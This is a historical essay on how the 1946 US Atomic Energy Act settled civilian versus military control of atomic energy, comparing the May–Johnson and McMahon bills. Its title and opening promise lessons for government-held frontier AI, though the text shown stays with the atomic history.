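# Civilian versus Military Control in the 1946 Atomic Energy Act, and What It Teaches about State-Held AI

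## The wartime bomb project and the law needed to replace it

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 (the 1946 Act) transferred the atomic bomb project from the army to the Atomic Energy Commission, a board of five civilians. President Harry Truman signed it on August 1, 1946, almost a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. It ended a long quarrel in which the War Department backed one bill and many of the project's scientists backed another. Nobody had a precedent to follow. Congress (1946) conceded in the act's first section that it could not yet determine how civilian uses of atomic energy would affect society. A government that came to hold a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, would face a similar problem in choosing which officials should own it, run it and decide on its use.

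Much of the dispute concerned two scarce metals. A bomb explodes when enough atoms of the right kind are brought together that each splitting atom causes others to split, and in 1945 only uranium-235 and plutonium would work. Uranium-235 makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so only physical separation in huge plants can concentrate it. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so engineers have to make it from ordinary uranium inside a reactor and then extract it. The 1946 Act calls such substances fissionable material. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the bomb project, reported its cost in his *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (April 23, 1945). He had spent $1,493 million by the end of March, including $1,148 million on construction. For that he expected one uranium bomb around August 1 and a second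 before the end of the year.

### The Manhattan District in August 1945

In August 1942 the army set up the Manhattan District within its Corps of Engineers to build the bomb, and Groves took charge a month later. A chart in *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010) shows the chain of command running from the President through Secretary of War Henry Stimson to Groves, and from Groves to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the district engineer. A small Military Policy Committee planned policy, and Groves carried out its decisions. One general and one admiral sat on the committee, but its chairman, Vannevar Bush, was a civilian scientist.

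The army commanded and paid for the project, but civilians did most of the physics and nearly all of the manufacturing, mainly through companies and universities under contract. DuPont ran the reactors at Hanford, in Washington State. Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide ran the two main uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The University of California held the contract for Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the design of the bomb. Leo Szilard, the Hungarian-born physicist who had helped Albert Einstein write to President Franklin Roosevelt about the bomb in 1939, worked at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory. He became one of the sharpest critics of the army's plans for peacetime. The project spanned thirteen states, according to the Nuclear Museum, and employed about 130,000 people at its peak, by Gosling's figure.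 In its *Initial Report of the Commission* (1947), the Atomic Energy Commission counted more than 5,000 people on the District's own payroll and more than 50,000 on its contractors' at the end of 1946, after heavy postwar losses of staff.

The Atomic Energy Commission wrote that the Manhattan District had operated "largely upon the wartime powers of the President", and in January 1947 the Commission was still adapting the District's contracts and agreements to peacetime. Control of uranium inside the United States also belonged to a temporary agency, the War Production Board. The District's funding was irregular too. Groves drew on two general army accounts, and Roosevelt had let only seven members of Congress know what the appropriations were for. Such secret funding could not continue after Truman announced the Hiroshima raid on August 6, 1945, and the government released the Smyth Report,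 the official technical account of the project, six days later.

Groves expected to hand over the project soon after the surrender. According to the Department of Energy's history of these months, he at first tried only to "hold the line" by keeping the good plants running, closing the marginal ones and stopping people from leaving. By early 1946, with no law in sight, he began to plan further ahead. He extended most of the expiring operating contracts at the major sites to mid-1947, but DuPont insisted on leaving Hanford, and General Electric took its place. In March the army put one of Hanford's three reactors on standby and cut the power of the other two, because their graphite cores were swelling and nobody knew whether it would stop. So many experienced people had left Los Alamos that the army judged it could no longer keep the plutonium bomb ready for war, so it fell back on the Hiroshima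 design, which used uranium-235 inefficiently.

Some of this decay would have happened under any law, because DuPont wanted to leave and the graphite in reactors swells with use. But Los Alamos lost staff partly because it lacked direction, and Congress took a year after Japan's surrender to decide who would provide it.

### Planning for a successor

Planning had begun well before the bomb worked. Bush, an engineer, headed the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the civilian agency that organized American science for the war. His closest colleague there was James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard. In July 1944 Bush, Conant and their colleague Irvin Stewart drafted a proposal for a law. According to EBSCO's *Atomic Energy Commission Is Established*, an encyclopedia entry, the proposal provided for a commission of twelve members appointed by the President. The commission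 would regulate every transfer of fissionable material and oversee the building and running of all production plants, as well as any experiment that used a significant amount of the material. Bush held as a general principle that a research body should not take orders from an agency with other business to run, and the army was such an agency.

In August 1944 the Military Policy Committee asked a panel under the physicist Richard Tolman what the government should do about atomic research after the war. According to Gosling, the panel recommended a peacetime version of Bush's office.

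A domestic agency could do nothing about other countries' bombs, so Bush and Conant took up that problem separately. In a paper for Stimson on September 30, 1944, they estimated that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most. They proposed an international organization through which all countries would freely exchange their atomic science. According to the Department of Energy's summary, the organization would have unimpeded access to laboratories, plants and military facilities throughout the world. Neither Bush nor Stimson passed the proposal on to Roosevelt. Secrecy made such ideas hard to discuss. *Biological Warfare* (2012), a post on a blog about the history of nuclear secrecy, describes how Bush and Conant worked openly on the regulation of germ weapons that autumn, privately aiming to try out rules they might later recommend for the bomb.

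In the spring of 1945, officials moved from writing memoranda to preparing a bill. George Harrison, an insurance executive serving as Stimson's assistant, recommended a select committee to advise the government on what should follow the war. Stimson formed it in May, with Truman's approval, and called it the Interim Committee because Congress would eventually create a permanent body. Its eight members were all civilians: Stimson, Harrison, Bush, Conant, the physicist Karl Compton and one representative each of the Navy Department, the State Department and the President. Historians mostly remember the committee for advising the use of the bomb on Japan without warning, but it was also responsible for legislation, and in June it asked Harrison to have a law drafted. He gave the job to two War Department lawyers, Brigadier General Kenneth Royall and William Marbury.

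The Interim Committee (1945) went over their draft on July 19, three days after the first test explosion. Harrison read out the cables he and Stimson had exchanged about the test, and the members then discussed who should sit on the new commission. The draft provided for nine commissioners, two of them army officers and two navy officers. Bush and Conant wanted civilians only. Royall defended including the officers, arguing that the field was mainly military and that Congress would act faster if the commission reflected that. Groves, who attended by invitation, suggested that some members should have military experience without representing the services. Harrison thought a separate military board would protect the army's interest well enough if the President could turn the whole field over to the military in war or a threatened emergency. Conant also worried about the commission's sweeping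 powers over university research, and Bush thought the secrecy clauses too broad.

The argument over officers on the board began inside the War Department's own advisory committee, before the public knew about the bomb. The men who wanted the officers off had helped to found the project and did not oppose the army in general. The committee sent the draft back for revision that day without settling the matter, and in August the revised text went to Truman and the other departments.

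### From the first test to the handover

Four members mattered most once Congress took over. Andrew May, a Kentucky Democrat who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, introduced the War Department's bill in the House, and Edwin Johnson, a Colorado Democrat, sponsored it in the Senate. Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired the Senate's special committee on atomic energy, put forward the rival bill. Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, held up the May–Johnson bill in the Senate and later found the middle position between the two camps. Truman, who had become President on Roosevelt's death in April 1945, asked Congress to pass the May–Johnson bill quickly but withdrew his support within months.

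Government control of atomic energy was never much in doubt. McMahon and Vandenberg had acted even before the War Department did. *Use of Atomic Energy* (1945), a report from Washington in New Zealand's *Evening Post* on September 10, stated that McMahon had introduced a bill to put atomic energy under federal control and ban private exploitation, and that Vandenberg had proposed a joint committee of six senators and six representatives to study the subject.

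| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 16, 1945 | Los Alamos scientists test a plutonium bomb in New Mexico |
| July 19 | The Interim Committee discusses the draft law |
| August 6 and 9 | American aircraft bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| August 14 | Japan surrenders |
| October 3 | May and Johnson introduce the War Department's bill |
| December 20 | McMahon introduces S. 1717, a later bill than his September one and the one that becomes, after amendment, the 1946 Act |
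| February 16, 1946 | News breaks of a Soviet spy ring in Canada |
| June 1 | The Senate passes an amended S. 1717 |
| July 20 | The House passes it, 265 to 79, with changes of its own |
| August 1 | Truman signs the compromise text |
| October 28 | Truman names the five commissioners |
| November 13 | The Commission holds its first formal meeting |
| January 1, 1947 | The Commission takes over the Manhattan District's property and civilian staff |

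### Four powers in one word

Both camps treated "control" of atomic energy as a single thing that either soldiers or civilians must have. Their arguments are easier to follow if we divide control into four powers.

Ownership means holding title to the materials and the plants. DuPont's employees ran the Hanford reactors, but the United States government owned the plutonium the reactors produced.

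Production decisions cover what to make and how much. When the army put a Hanford reactor on standby in March 1946, it accepted less plutonium that year so that it would have a working reactor later.

Custody is physical possession of finished weapons or their nuclear parts. Whoever guards the storage vault and keeps the key has custody, even if another department legally owns them.

Use means the authority to order an attack. Gosling writes that after Nagasaki, Truman delayed a third atomic attack while his government considered Japan's offer to surrender, even though the military had the bombs and the aircraft.

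In August 1945, the War Department managed the government's property, decided on production and had custody of the bombs, while the President made the final decision on their use. A law could divide these powers quite differently or leave one of them out, and people who agreed about ownership could still argue over custody.

The American tradition of civilian control of the military applies more to some of these powers than to others. The Constitution makes the elected President commander in chief, gives Congress the power to declare war and raise armies, and forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time. These rules came from an old fear of standing armies that answer only to their own officers. The tradition requires soldiers to obey elected civilians, but it has never required them to give up their weapons. In 1945 the army kept its own shells and bombers, and no one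 called that a breach of the Constitution.

By this standard the Manhattan District had been under civilian control all along, since Groves answered to Stimson and Stimson to the President. The War Department's critics also wanted to keep officers from directing a whole field of science, and perhaps a future industry, in peacetime. They had a fair argument from tradition about who should set policy and decide on production, but a weaker one about who should store the bombs, because armies ordinarily store weapons.

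An agency with a civilian board can still be partly military. Under Harrison's suggestion of July 1945, a commission could have run the entire field in peacetime, and the President could have transferred all of it to the military. The Commission that Congress created combined civilian and military elements from its first day. Truman's transfer order gave it all fissionable material and all atomic weapons and their parts, which put ownership entirely in civilian hands. But the Atomic Energy Commission had already arranged with the War and Navy Departments that operations "essentially military in character" would stay under military jurisdiction. It asked the two departments to name officers who might head its Division of Military Application, the office that would relate military planning to research and production. It also appointed Colonel Nichols, who had run the District for Groves, as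 its acting deputy general manager, with instructions to the staff to carry on as before.

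## The War Department's case and the May–Johnson bill

Kenneth Royall and William Marbury modeled their July 1945 draft bill on the Manhattan District's division between policy and execution. Nine part-time commissioners, five civilians and four officers, would set policy, and a full-time administrator and a deputy would run the plants and laboratories. Four boards of technically qualified people would advise on military uses, industry, research and medicine. The commissioners would serve indefinite terms, and the President would have only limited power to remove them. The two lawyers wanted experts to manage atomic energy with as little political interference as possible.

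### From the July draft to the October bill

When the Interim Committee discussed the draft on July 19, it left the question of the officers' seats open but worked out many of the other details. Its members wanted to pay commissioners by the day, because they thought salaries would expose the positions to political pressure. Groves suggested that the administrator work under general rules, without asking the commission to approve individual decisions. Both proposals shifted power toward the administrator. The committee put the administrator's salary at about $15,000 and the deputy's at about $12,000. It also wanted flexible accounting, like that of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the government corporation that ran the dams around Oak Ridge. The commission would answer to federal auditors, but it could exempt some spending from detailed audit by certifying it as necessary in the national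 interest.

Bush and Conant won several concessions for science. The committee agreed that the bill should require the commission to set a quantitative limit below which university laboratories could experiment freely, and Karl Compton suggested basing the limit on the energy an experiment released. Bush persuaded the others to include a statement of intent that the commission would normally rely on universities for basic research. He also wanted the law to permit any publication that did not endanger national security. The members generally agreed that the United States might lose its lead if it restricted publication too tightly.

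Two lieutenants, George Allan and George Duff, both lawyers from the Manhattan District, did the redrafting. So the army unit that ran the project also revised the plan for its successor, though it worked from civilians' comments as well as Groves's. When the revised text circulated within the government in August, only the State Department objected, because it was still trying to work out an international agreement.

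The quota of four officers appears to have been dropped by the time May and Johnson introduced the bill on October 3. Robert Patterson, who had just succeeded Stimson as Secretary of War, urged the House Military Affairs Committee to act quickly on a nine-man commission, according to a photograph caption in the Truman Library's *Legislative hearings*. Critics who looked for signs of army control in the bill focused on the posts of administrator and deputy, which an express clause allowed members of the armed forces to hold. An 1870 statute barred active army officers from civil office, so without the clause a general would have had to give up his commission to take either job. The drafters therefore made serving officers eligible deliberately.

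The Congressional Record (1945) for October 3 shows that the Senate sent every bill introduced that day to a committee except Johnson's, S. 1463, which it left lying on the table. Because no Senate committee was in charge of the bill, the first hearings took place in the House, before the committee that May chaired.

### What the commission could have done

According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the commission would have taken over all raw materials and deposits, plants, equipment, technical information and patents, and all contracts related to the production of fissionable material. It would have held two of the four powers, ownership and production decisions, with hardly any exceptions. Royall and Marbury had also given it authority to acquire property, do its own research, regulate everyone else's research and run its own security system.

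Accounts of the bill's secrecy penalties differ. *The May-Johnson Bill*, a chapter of the Department of Energy's history of the project, puts them at ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine, while the National WWII Museum gives five years and the same fine. The fine was more than six times the yearly salary the Interim Committee had proposed for the administrator. The commission would have written the security rules that these penalties enforced.

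Bush's protection for research turned out to be weak. Scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and other laboratories pointed out that the bill urged the commission to advance science and the general welfare but gave no way to enforce this. A statement of intent does not bind a body that few people can overrule. The bill's supporters had to trust the commissioners' good sense, and they thought they could find commissioners who deserved that trust.

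### The case for the bill

May allowed one day of public hearings, October 9. Groves, Bush and Conant all testified that the commission needed its sweeping powers and that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic energy. Patterson told the committee that atomic energy was too big for any one government agency and that the War Department wanted to be rid of the responsibility, and none of the other three asked Congress to leave the project with the army. Groves argued much the same as Patterson in his opening statement to the Senate's special committee (National Security Archive). He wanted a special commission whose only duty would be to supervise and control atomic development, and which would be "independent of any existing Government agency," including the War Department.

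Much of the testimony concerned security. Isaiah Bowman, a geographer and the president of Johns Hopkins University, told the House committee that "the war is not over, only the military phase of it". Bush sympathized with colleagues who wanted above all to prevent another war, but he expected every nation to seek an equal footing in anything as powerful as atomic energy. He argued that "the present state of world affairs demands a strong United States", and that this required a domestic law. The argument had some force in October 1945, because no international agreement existed, nobody could say when one would, and the wartime arrangements were running out.

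Supporters argued that part-time posts would attract more eminent commissioners. According to *The McMahon Bill*, another chapter of the Department of Energy's history, Groves made this argument when he opposed McMahon's later bill, which required full-time members. Bush and Conant had guided the bomb project while running large institutions, and a salaried post in Washington would have forced such men to choose between government work and their own careers. With day rates and long terms, they could keep those careers and would owe little to whichever party held the White House. Reactors and separation plants also take years to build, and a board that changed with every election might keep revising its predecessors' unfinished plans.

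Later appointments partly support Groves's argument. The full-time Commission that took over in 1947 attracted able people, including David Lilienthal, former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, and Robert Bacher, a Manhattan Project physicist. But neither Bush nor Conant sat on it, though Conant served on its part-time advisory committee. The full-time rule probably kept a few famous people off the Commission. It also gave commissioners enough time to check what their staff were doing, an advantage that Groves's argument omits.

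Three leading physicists, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, also considered the bill acceptable, although *The May-Johnson Bill* notes that Oppenheimer had some misgivings. All three had worked closely with its sponsors as members of the scientific panel that advised the Interim Committee, and they had seen Bush and Conant defend university research from the inside. They also knew that delay was hurting Los Alamos, and an imperfect commission could at least give the laboratories a budget and a program. Many of their colleagues in Chicago and Oak Ridge disagreed. These colleagues had put up with military control of research during the war and expected it to end when the war did.

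Those colleagues called the single day of hearings a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion", and May added a second day on October 18. The printed record of both days, the House Military Affairs Committee's *Atomic energy* (1945), runs to 141 pages. According to TIME's *The Guilty Men*, the committee received many protests from scientists and began to overhaul the bill. It then reported a new version, H.R. 4566, to which some members attached minority views, according to a catalogue entry for the committee's *Atomic energy act of 1945* (1945). The bill never got beyond the committee's report, although the National WWII Museum writes that it "sailed through the House".

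### Was it a military bill?

The May–Johnson bill was labeled a military-control bill early on. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that the army helped draft the bill and endorsed it, and that Congress and eventually Truman rejected it for giving the military too much power. The Nuclear Museum's summary is more careful, saying the bill would have given complete control to the government "and possibly the military". The army's official history points out that the bill also provided for civilian control, even though McMahon presented the contest as one between soldiers and civilians.

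If the quota of four officers had been removed, the bill did not require any officer to serve as a commissioner, administrator or deputy. A President could have appointed nine civilian commissioners, the administrator and deputy could also have been civilians, and the War Department would have lost its plants to an agency outside its chain of command. On this reading, the army's history is right. The War Department was proposing to give up an organization it had built and commanded, which is hard to reconcile with a plan for permanent army rule.

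But the bill also allowed officers to fill both full-time posts, under commissioners who would have met only from time to time. If Congress had adopted Groves's suggestion from July, the administrator would not have needed approval for individual decisions either. Another clause required the administrator to keep the deputy fully informed, which critics read as a sign that the War Department had an army officer in mind for administrator and a navy officer for deputy. The clause is weak evidence of that, since any deputy who may have to take over needs to be kept informed, but the suspicion was reasonable because hardly anyone outside the Manhattan District had ever run such plants.

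According to the National WWII Museum, the exception was narrower. The drafters meant both posts for civilians, and officers could hold them only if the President had declared a threat to security. This resembles the emergency power that Harrison had proposed in July. Other accounts mention no such condition. Even with the condition, a President could have opened the posts to officers within a year or two by declaring the Soviet Union a threat.

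Officers could very probably have run the project under this bill, perhaps from its first day. Groves knew the plants and contractors better than anyone else in government, and the bill would have allowed him to become administrator while remaining a general. Even the civilian Commission of 1947 relied on Colonel Nichols at first, but he served temporarily, under five full-time commissioners who could watch him every day. The bill's part-time commission would have found it much harder to overrule an officer in the top job.

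The label "military bill" therefore described the text poorly, but it was a fair warning about how the agency might have worked. It also drew attention away from a fault that would have remained even if Congress had barred every military officer from the agency.

### The trouble with independence

Civilian control traditionally means obedience to elected civilians, and by that test the May–Johnson bill offered less control than the Manhattan District had. During the war the President could have dismissed Groves or Stimson immediately, but the Royall–Marbury design would have placed the same work under commissioners whom he could not easily remove. In a petition that Szilard brought, scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge objected that neither the commission nor the administrator would be responsible to the President or any other authority, and that their own security rules could hide their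 actions from criticism.

Harold Smith, director of the Bureau of the Budget, had been fighting a similar design all year. The Bureau was the President's staff for reviewing spending and organization. Lee (2022), in *Presidential Management and Budgeting from War to Peace*, reconstructs the quarrel largely from Smith's papers. It began over Bush's plan for a national research foundation run by a board of scientists. In June 1945 Smith brought Truman letters to sign, addressed to the War and Navy Departments, insisting that military research stay under government control and not pass to the National Academy of Sciences. Truman signed them and remarked, "We cannot let this outfit run the Government."

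In October, the month of the May–Johnson hearings, Smith told a Senate committee why he objected to having a board run the research foundation. He said a President who disliked the board's policy would have trouble finding out which members were responsible. He preferred a single administrator whom the President appointed and could dismiss, with a board that only gave advice. He told the senators that he would not offer advice on the theory of the atomic bomb, but that he knew something about public administration and felt a duty to keep scientists from making a mistake in it. His objection applies at least as well to the May–Johnson commission, because its mistakes would involve bombs rather than grants and so would matter more.

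Smith testified on atomic energy before the Senate's special committee in early 1946. He wanted an entirely civilian agency within the executive branch. If the senators insisted on a commission, he asked that its members serve at the President's pleasure. He wanted only three members because he expected seats on a larger board to go to special interests. He also wanted a strong general manager, appointed by the President, to relay all the commission's instructions so that division heads could not play one commissioner off against another. According to Lee, Truman approved of Smith's approach. Smith and Groves thus agreed that one executive should run daily operations but disagreed about how firmly the President should control the people at the top.

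One senator suggested the independent regulatory commissions as a model. In 1935 the Supreme Court had allowed Congress to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal at will, partly because they judged cases much as a court does. Smith replied that managing atomic energy involved no such judging. Royall, who helped draft the bill, had told the Interim Committee in July that it gave the commission no quasi-judicial power, and the committee agreed that it should have none. The bill still gave the commission the independence of a regulatory commission, without the function that usually justified it.

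Royall and Marbury still had a reason for wanting distance from politics. A President can fill an agency with party loyalists, and Smith's rule of service at the President's pleasure would have made that easier. This risk is serious in basic research, where politicians have little to contribute to the choice of experiments. In bomb production, the greater risk is a commission too independent of the President. The number of bombs the country needs depends on its foreign policy and war plans, which are the President's responsibility, and a commission that set its own production program could have undercut both.

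It is unclear whether Smith's staff had a proper chance to object before October 3. The National WWII Museum reports that people at the time were surprised that neither the Bureau of the Budget nor any other agency had approved the bill. *The May-Johnson Bill* reports instead that Truman pressed for quick passage after the affected agencies had approved it. The departments saw the draft in August, so the real complaint may have been that the Bureau never formally cleared it. John Snyder, who headed the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, later gave Truman his own analysis of the bill's faults, including its neglect of peaceful uses.

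Truman had dropped the bill by the end of 1945. In a letter to McMahon of February 2, 1946 (Truman Library, 1946), he asked for a commission composed only of civilians working full-time for the government. He preferred three members because he thought experience had shown larger groups to be unwieldy. He added that the rule should not disqualify former officers, so Groves could have served once he had left the army.

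## The scientists' case and the first McMahon bill

The scientists who fought the May–Johnson bill had helped build the bomb but had not helped draft the bill. Some had already tried to change policy from inside the project. In July 1945, according to the National WWII Museum, Manhattan Project scientists petitioned Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless the United States first published its surrender terms and gave Japan a chance to accept them. Because the project was secret, that dispute stayed inside the laboratories. After Hiroshima the scientists could speak more freely about the weapon's dangers, and in October they had a specific bill to oppose.

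### Chicago and Oak Ridge organize

Leo Szilard led the protest with Harold Urey, the Columbia University chemist who discovered heavy hydrogen, and Edward Condon, a physicist who had also worked on the project. Szilard brought the House committee the Chicago and Oak Ridge petition objecting to a commission that answered to nobody. On October 18 he and Herbert Anderson, a physicist from the Chicago laboratory, added the more practical objection that the bill was so strict it would keep young scientists out of the field. A graduate student could easily choose a branch of physics in which publishing a result carried no risk of prison. TIME reported that Urey favored a worldwide ban on making atomic weapons.

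The Atomic Scientists of Chicago also recruited Edward Levi, a law professor at their university. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Atomic Energy Commission* (2016) quotes his objection that the bill "would constitute a judgement as to how research can be best carried out." The commission would have regulated everyone else's atomic research as well as its own, so its rules would have determined which laboratories could work on what. Levi thought the government should not back such a law. His objection would have applied equally whether the nine board members were professors or generals.

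Some scientists thought nationalizing atomic research would be a fatal error and, by TIME's account, talked of breaking the army's security rules to force a showdown. Ordinary lobbying worked well enough. Szilard and others met a group of members of Congress in Washington, and May granted a second day of hearings. In November the scientists formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, later the Federation of American Scientists, with a small Washington office and one secretary. Their supporters set up an Emergency Conference for the Civilian Control of Atomic Energy. Helen Gahagan Douglas, a Democratic representative from California, argued that the bill affected relations with every other nation and that the public needed to know more before Congress acted.

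The National WWII Museum lists the League of Women Voters, the Congress of Industrial Organizations, the Farm Bureau and the General Federation of Women's Clubs among the scientists' allies. These organizations were very large, but atomic energy was only one of their concerns and may have been a late one. The Congressional Record (1945) for December 20 prints the resolutions that the board of the women's clubs had adopted on December 1, which covered price controls, opium, radio monitoring and the United Nations, among other subjects. Only the resolution on military training mentioned the bomb, and it called ideas about adequate defense "as yet confused". None of the resolutions took a position on who should run atomic energy. The scientists had therefore stopped the House bill before at least one of their main allies had a policy on it.

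They had also done it without wartime leaders such as Bush, Conant and Fermi, who accepted the bill. Yet the two groups agreed about research. Fermi said that scientists were willing to work for the government but could not under such controls, and that the country would lose its scientific lead "unless research is free and outside of control." He could say this and still accept the bill if he expected sensible people to administer it. Bush and Conant would probably have known most of the commissioners personally, but a junior chemist at Oak Ridge needed the protection written into the law because he would not have known them.

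### Truman drops the May–Johnson bill

Truman had two reasons to change his mind. The National WWII Museum stresses that the hearings and the public protest convinced him the bill went against expert opinion, and that John Snyder advised him that a good law would have to rest on scientific ideas and expertise. Harold Smith argued that the bill would leave the President unable to dismiss the people in charge. Truman's later statements covered both reasons, but he returned most insistently to his own responsibility for national security, so Smith's argument probably counted for at least as much as the protests. Truman also had little to lose by changing his mind, because the bill was by then stuck in the Senate and losing support.

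Vandenberg tried and failed to create a joint committee of the two houses. McMahon then persuaded the Senate to set up its own special committee, which he chaired. According to Gosling, it held daily hearings until December 20. Condon, one of the fiercest critics of the May–Johnson bill, became the committee's adviser and guided the senators as they spent much of November and December learning nuclear physics.

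### Who wrote S. 1717

On December 20 McMahon introduced S. 1717, and the Senate referred it to his special committee. Accounts disagree about who wrote it. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History names McMahon, with help from atomic scientists. The National WWII Museum credits the committee, but it dates the bill to early January, two weeks after McMahon introduced it. The committee is also unlikely to have written the bill because its eleven members, as listed by the American Institute of Physics (AIP), included Vandenberg and Edwin Johnson, the Senate sponsor of the rival bill.

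Two lawyers on the executive side, Byron Miller and James Newman, did most of the drafting. According to SNAC's *Byron S. Miller Papers 1941-1946*, an archival guide, Miller had a law degree from the University of Chicago and worked during the war in the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, which Snyder headed. AIP's *Byron S. Miller papers, 1941-1946* says his files contain drafts of the legislation. *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition*, a blog post from Atomic Insights, counts him among the people most responsible for writing the law and getting it through Congress. Miller published his own history of the act, *A Law Is Passed* (1948), in the University of Chicago's law review.

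The office that explained the faults of the May–Johnson bill to Truman also employed a main author of its replacement. The scientists supplied much of the argument and most of the publicity, but people who worked for the President's staff wrote the text. This helps explain why a bill so closely associated with free research also gave the President so much authority.

### What the bill provided

S. 1717 created a commission of five full-time members. The President would appoint them with the Senate's consent, for no fixed term, and could dismiss them without showing misconduct. McMahon reserved no seat for a military officer and created no military body to review the commission's decisions.

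The commission would own the fissionable material and the plants that made it, as it would have under the War Department's bill. It would also make and store the bombs. Taking custody away from the armed forces angered Groves, according to the National WWII Museum. It also went further than the American tradition of civilian control required. The bill left the decision to use a bomb with the President. If he wanted the army to have some bombs, he could tell the commissioners to hand them over and replace any who refused.

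The bill treated research very differently from weapons. Its stated aims included public welfare, a higher standard of living, free competition and world peace. It called for basic scientific results to circulate freely and for as much openness as possible about the related technology. Its information section was titled "Dissemination of Information", according to *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an online encyclopedia article. *The President and the Bomb* says this first version expressed the Manhattan Project scientists' views and strongly emphasized research and openness.

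The Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy opened hearings on the bill on January 22, 1946, according to the catalogue entry for its *Atomic energy act of 1946, hearings* (1946). Groves opposed the bill for its weak security, small military role and full-time commissioners. The scientists defended it, arguing that military secrecy slows science, that peaceful uses need civilian managers, that army ownership would damage talks on international control, and that whoever runs atomic energy must answer to elected officials. These arguments are largely independent and differ considerably in strength.

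### Does military secrecy slow science?

Scientists find errors by reading and criticizing each other's work, and they earn credit by publishing first. Secrecy interferes with both. The critics had good examples from the project's own history. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, Lyman Briggs, the head of the government's uranium committee, failed to pass on an early draft of a 1941 British report that found a bomb feasible. The physicist Gregory Breit was similarly secretive about research on fast neutrons, which drive a bomb's explosion. The two men together probably delayed the American effort significantly. Irvin Stewart, who had helped Bush and Conant draft their 1944 proposal, later conceded that Bush's wartime office had probably gone too far in separating research groups.

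These examples support the claim that secrecy slows science, but physicists, not soldiers, were responsible for the secrecy. Szilard was the first. In *Reminiscences* (1968) he recalled applying for a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and then giving it to the British Admiralty, because assigning it to a government was the only way to keep it from becoming public. In February 1939 he started asking colleagues to withhold their results on uranium. By June 1940 Breit was running a committee that reviewed papers on nuclear fission before publication, though no official had ordered him to.

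Civilians also introduced the rule that Manhattan Project scientists resented most, which limited each person to the secret information his own tasks required. The National Defense Research Committee, which Bush chaired and on which Conant sat, adopted it in 1940 to show the armed services that professors could keep secrets. Groves enforced the rule and perhaps tightened it. In February 1946 he told McMahon's committee that all his security measures followed written instructions from Roosevelt.

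Secrecy had some large benefits too. American scientists withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons down inside a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Open publication might have corrected their mistake. But a Soviet physicist noticed how few articles on the nucleus American journals were printing in 1940 and 1941, and concluded that the Americans had made the subject secret.

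In his statement of August 6, 1945, which Relyea (2017) quotes, Truman said that the government would normally have published everything about its atomic work but that circumstances did not allow it. A civilian commission that owned bombs would face the same circumstances, and so might classify just as much as the army did. The scientists were right about the harm secrecy caused, but replacing officers with civilians would not have ended it. The bill's rules on publication were a better remedy and mattered more to research than its ban on officers.

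### Do peaceful uses need civilian managers?

To many scientists, the May–Johnson bill seemed to reflect an army view of atomic energy as mainly a weapon. An army exists to prepare for war, so an officer dividing scarce plutonium between bombs and medical research would have good reason to favor the bombs. Truman took up the point in his letter to McMahon of February 1, 1946, where he called the benefits of atomic energy "the heritage of the people" (Truman Library text). He wanted the government to own all fissionable material but private companies to develop the devices that used it, with patent holders required to license their inventions for a reasonable fee.

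Royall had already answered for the War Department that the field was mainly military, and Isaiah Bowman told the House committee that the country still had to be prepared in a world "not yet gentled to the ways of peace." The facts supported them for the next few years. Physicians and biologists could use radioactive materials from reactors almost immediately, but no reactor generated usable electricity until an experimental one in Idaho did in 1951. Almost everything the plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge made in 1946 was useful chiefly for bombs.

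The scientists had a better argument about the longer term. The first managers of a new field decide whom to train and what to build, and a reactor program takes many years. A board with no duty to develop civilian uses could postpone them indefinitely without breaking any law. That is a reason to write the duty into the statute, as S. 1717 did, and to appoint people who would take it seriously, but it does not prove that retired or serving officers could never do so.

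### Would army ownership spoil international control?

Many of the scientists cared about this more than anything else in the bill. They feared that continued military control would lead other governments to think the United States regarded atomic energy as a weapon to guard, just when it was asking them to give up such weapons. They also wanted to share findings with colleagues abroad, which the May–Johnson penalties would have made dangerous. Bush, however, argued that other nations would seek an equal footing anyway.

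Truman's concern was more practical. His letter asked for a commission that could immediately carry out an international agreement, including inspections and limits on production. At his news conference of March 14, in the Truman Library's transcript (1946), he said he had delayed naming the American representative to the United Nations atomic energy commission because he hoped Congress would legislate first. He said a law was not strictly necessary but would give the representative a better chance to speak for the country. Any clear law, including the May–Johnson bill, would have helped in this way.

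Later events favored Bush. That month a government committee published the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which proposed giving an international authority responsibility for atomic energy worldwide. The plan would have required the United States to hand over its secrets, which many American officials would not accept. Discoveries of Soviet espionage made agreement even harder. These obstacles would have been the same whether a general or a civilian managed Oak Ridge. Civilian ownership may have made the American offer look more sincere, but the talks failed anyway, and the scientists' prediction that military ownership would wreck them was never tested.

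### Who must answer to the voters?

The scientists' strongest claim, made in the petition, was that the May–Johnson commission would answer to nobody and could hide its mistakes. S. 1717 addressed the first problem by letting the President dismiss commissioners. Defenders of the May–Johnson bill replied that long terms kept party politics out of technical work. Groves's complaint about the small military role raised a different problem, that the armed forces would have to plan for war with weapons they neither made nor held.

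Truman sided firmly with the scientists on civilian control. In January he pressed the Secretaries of War and the Navy to accept an all-civilian commission. His February letter to McMahon listed five requirements, beginning with a commission of full-time civilians. The others were the ownership rules, the patent rules, readiness for international agreements and freedom for independent research. On research he quoted his October 3 message to Congress, which attributed the strength of American science and industry to "the spirit of free inquiry".

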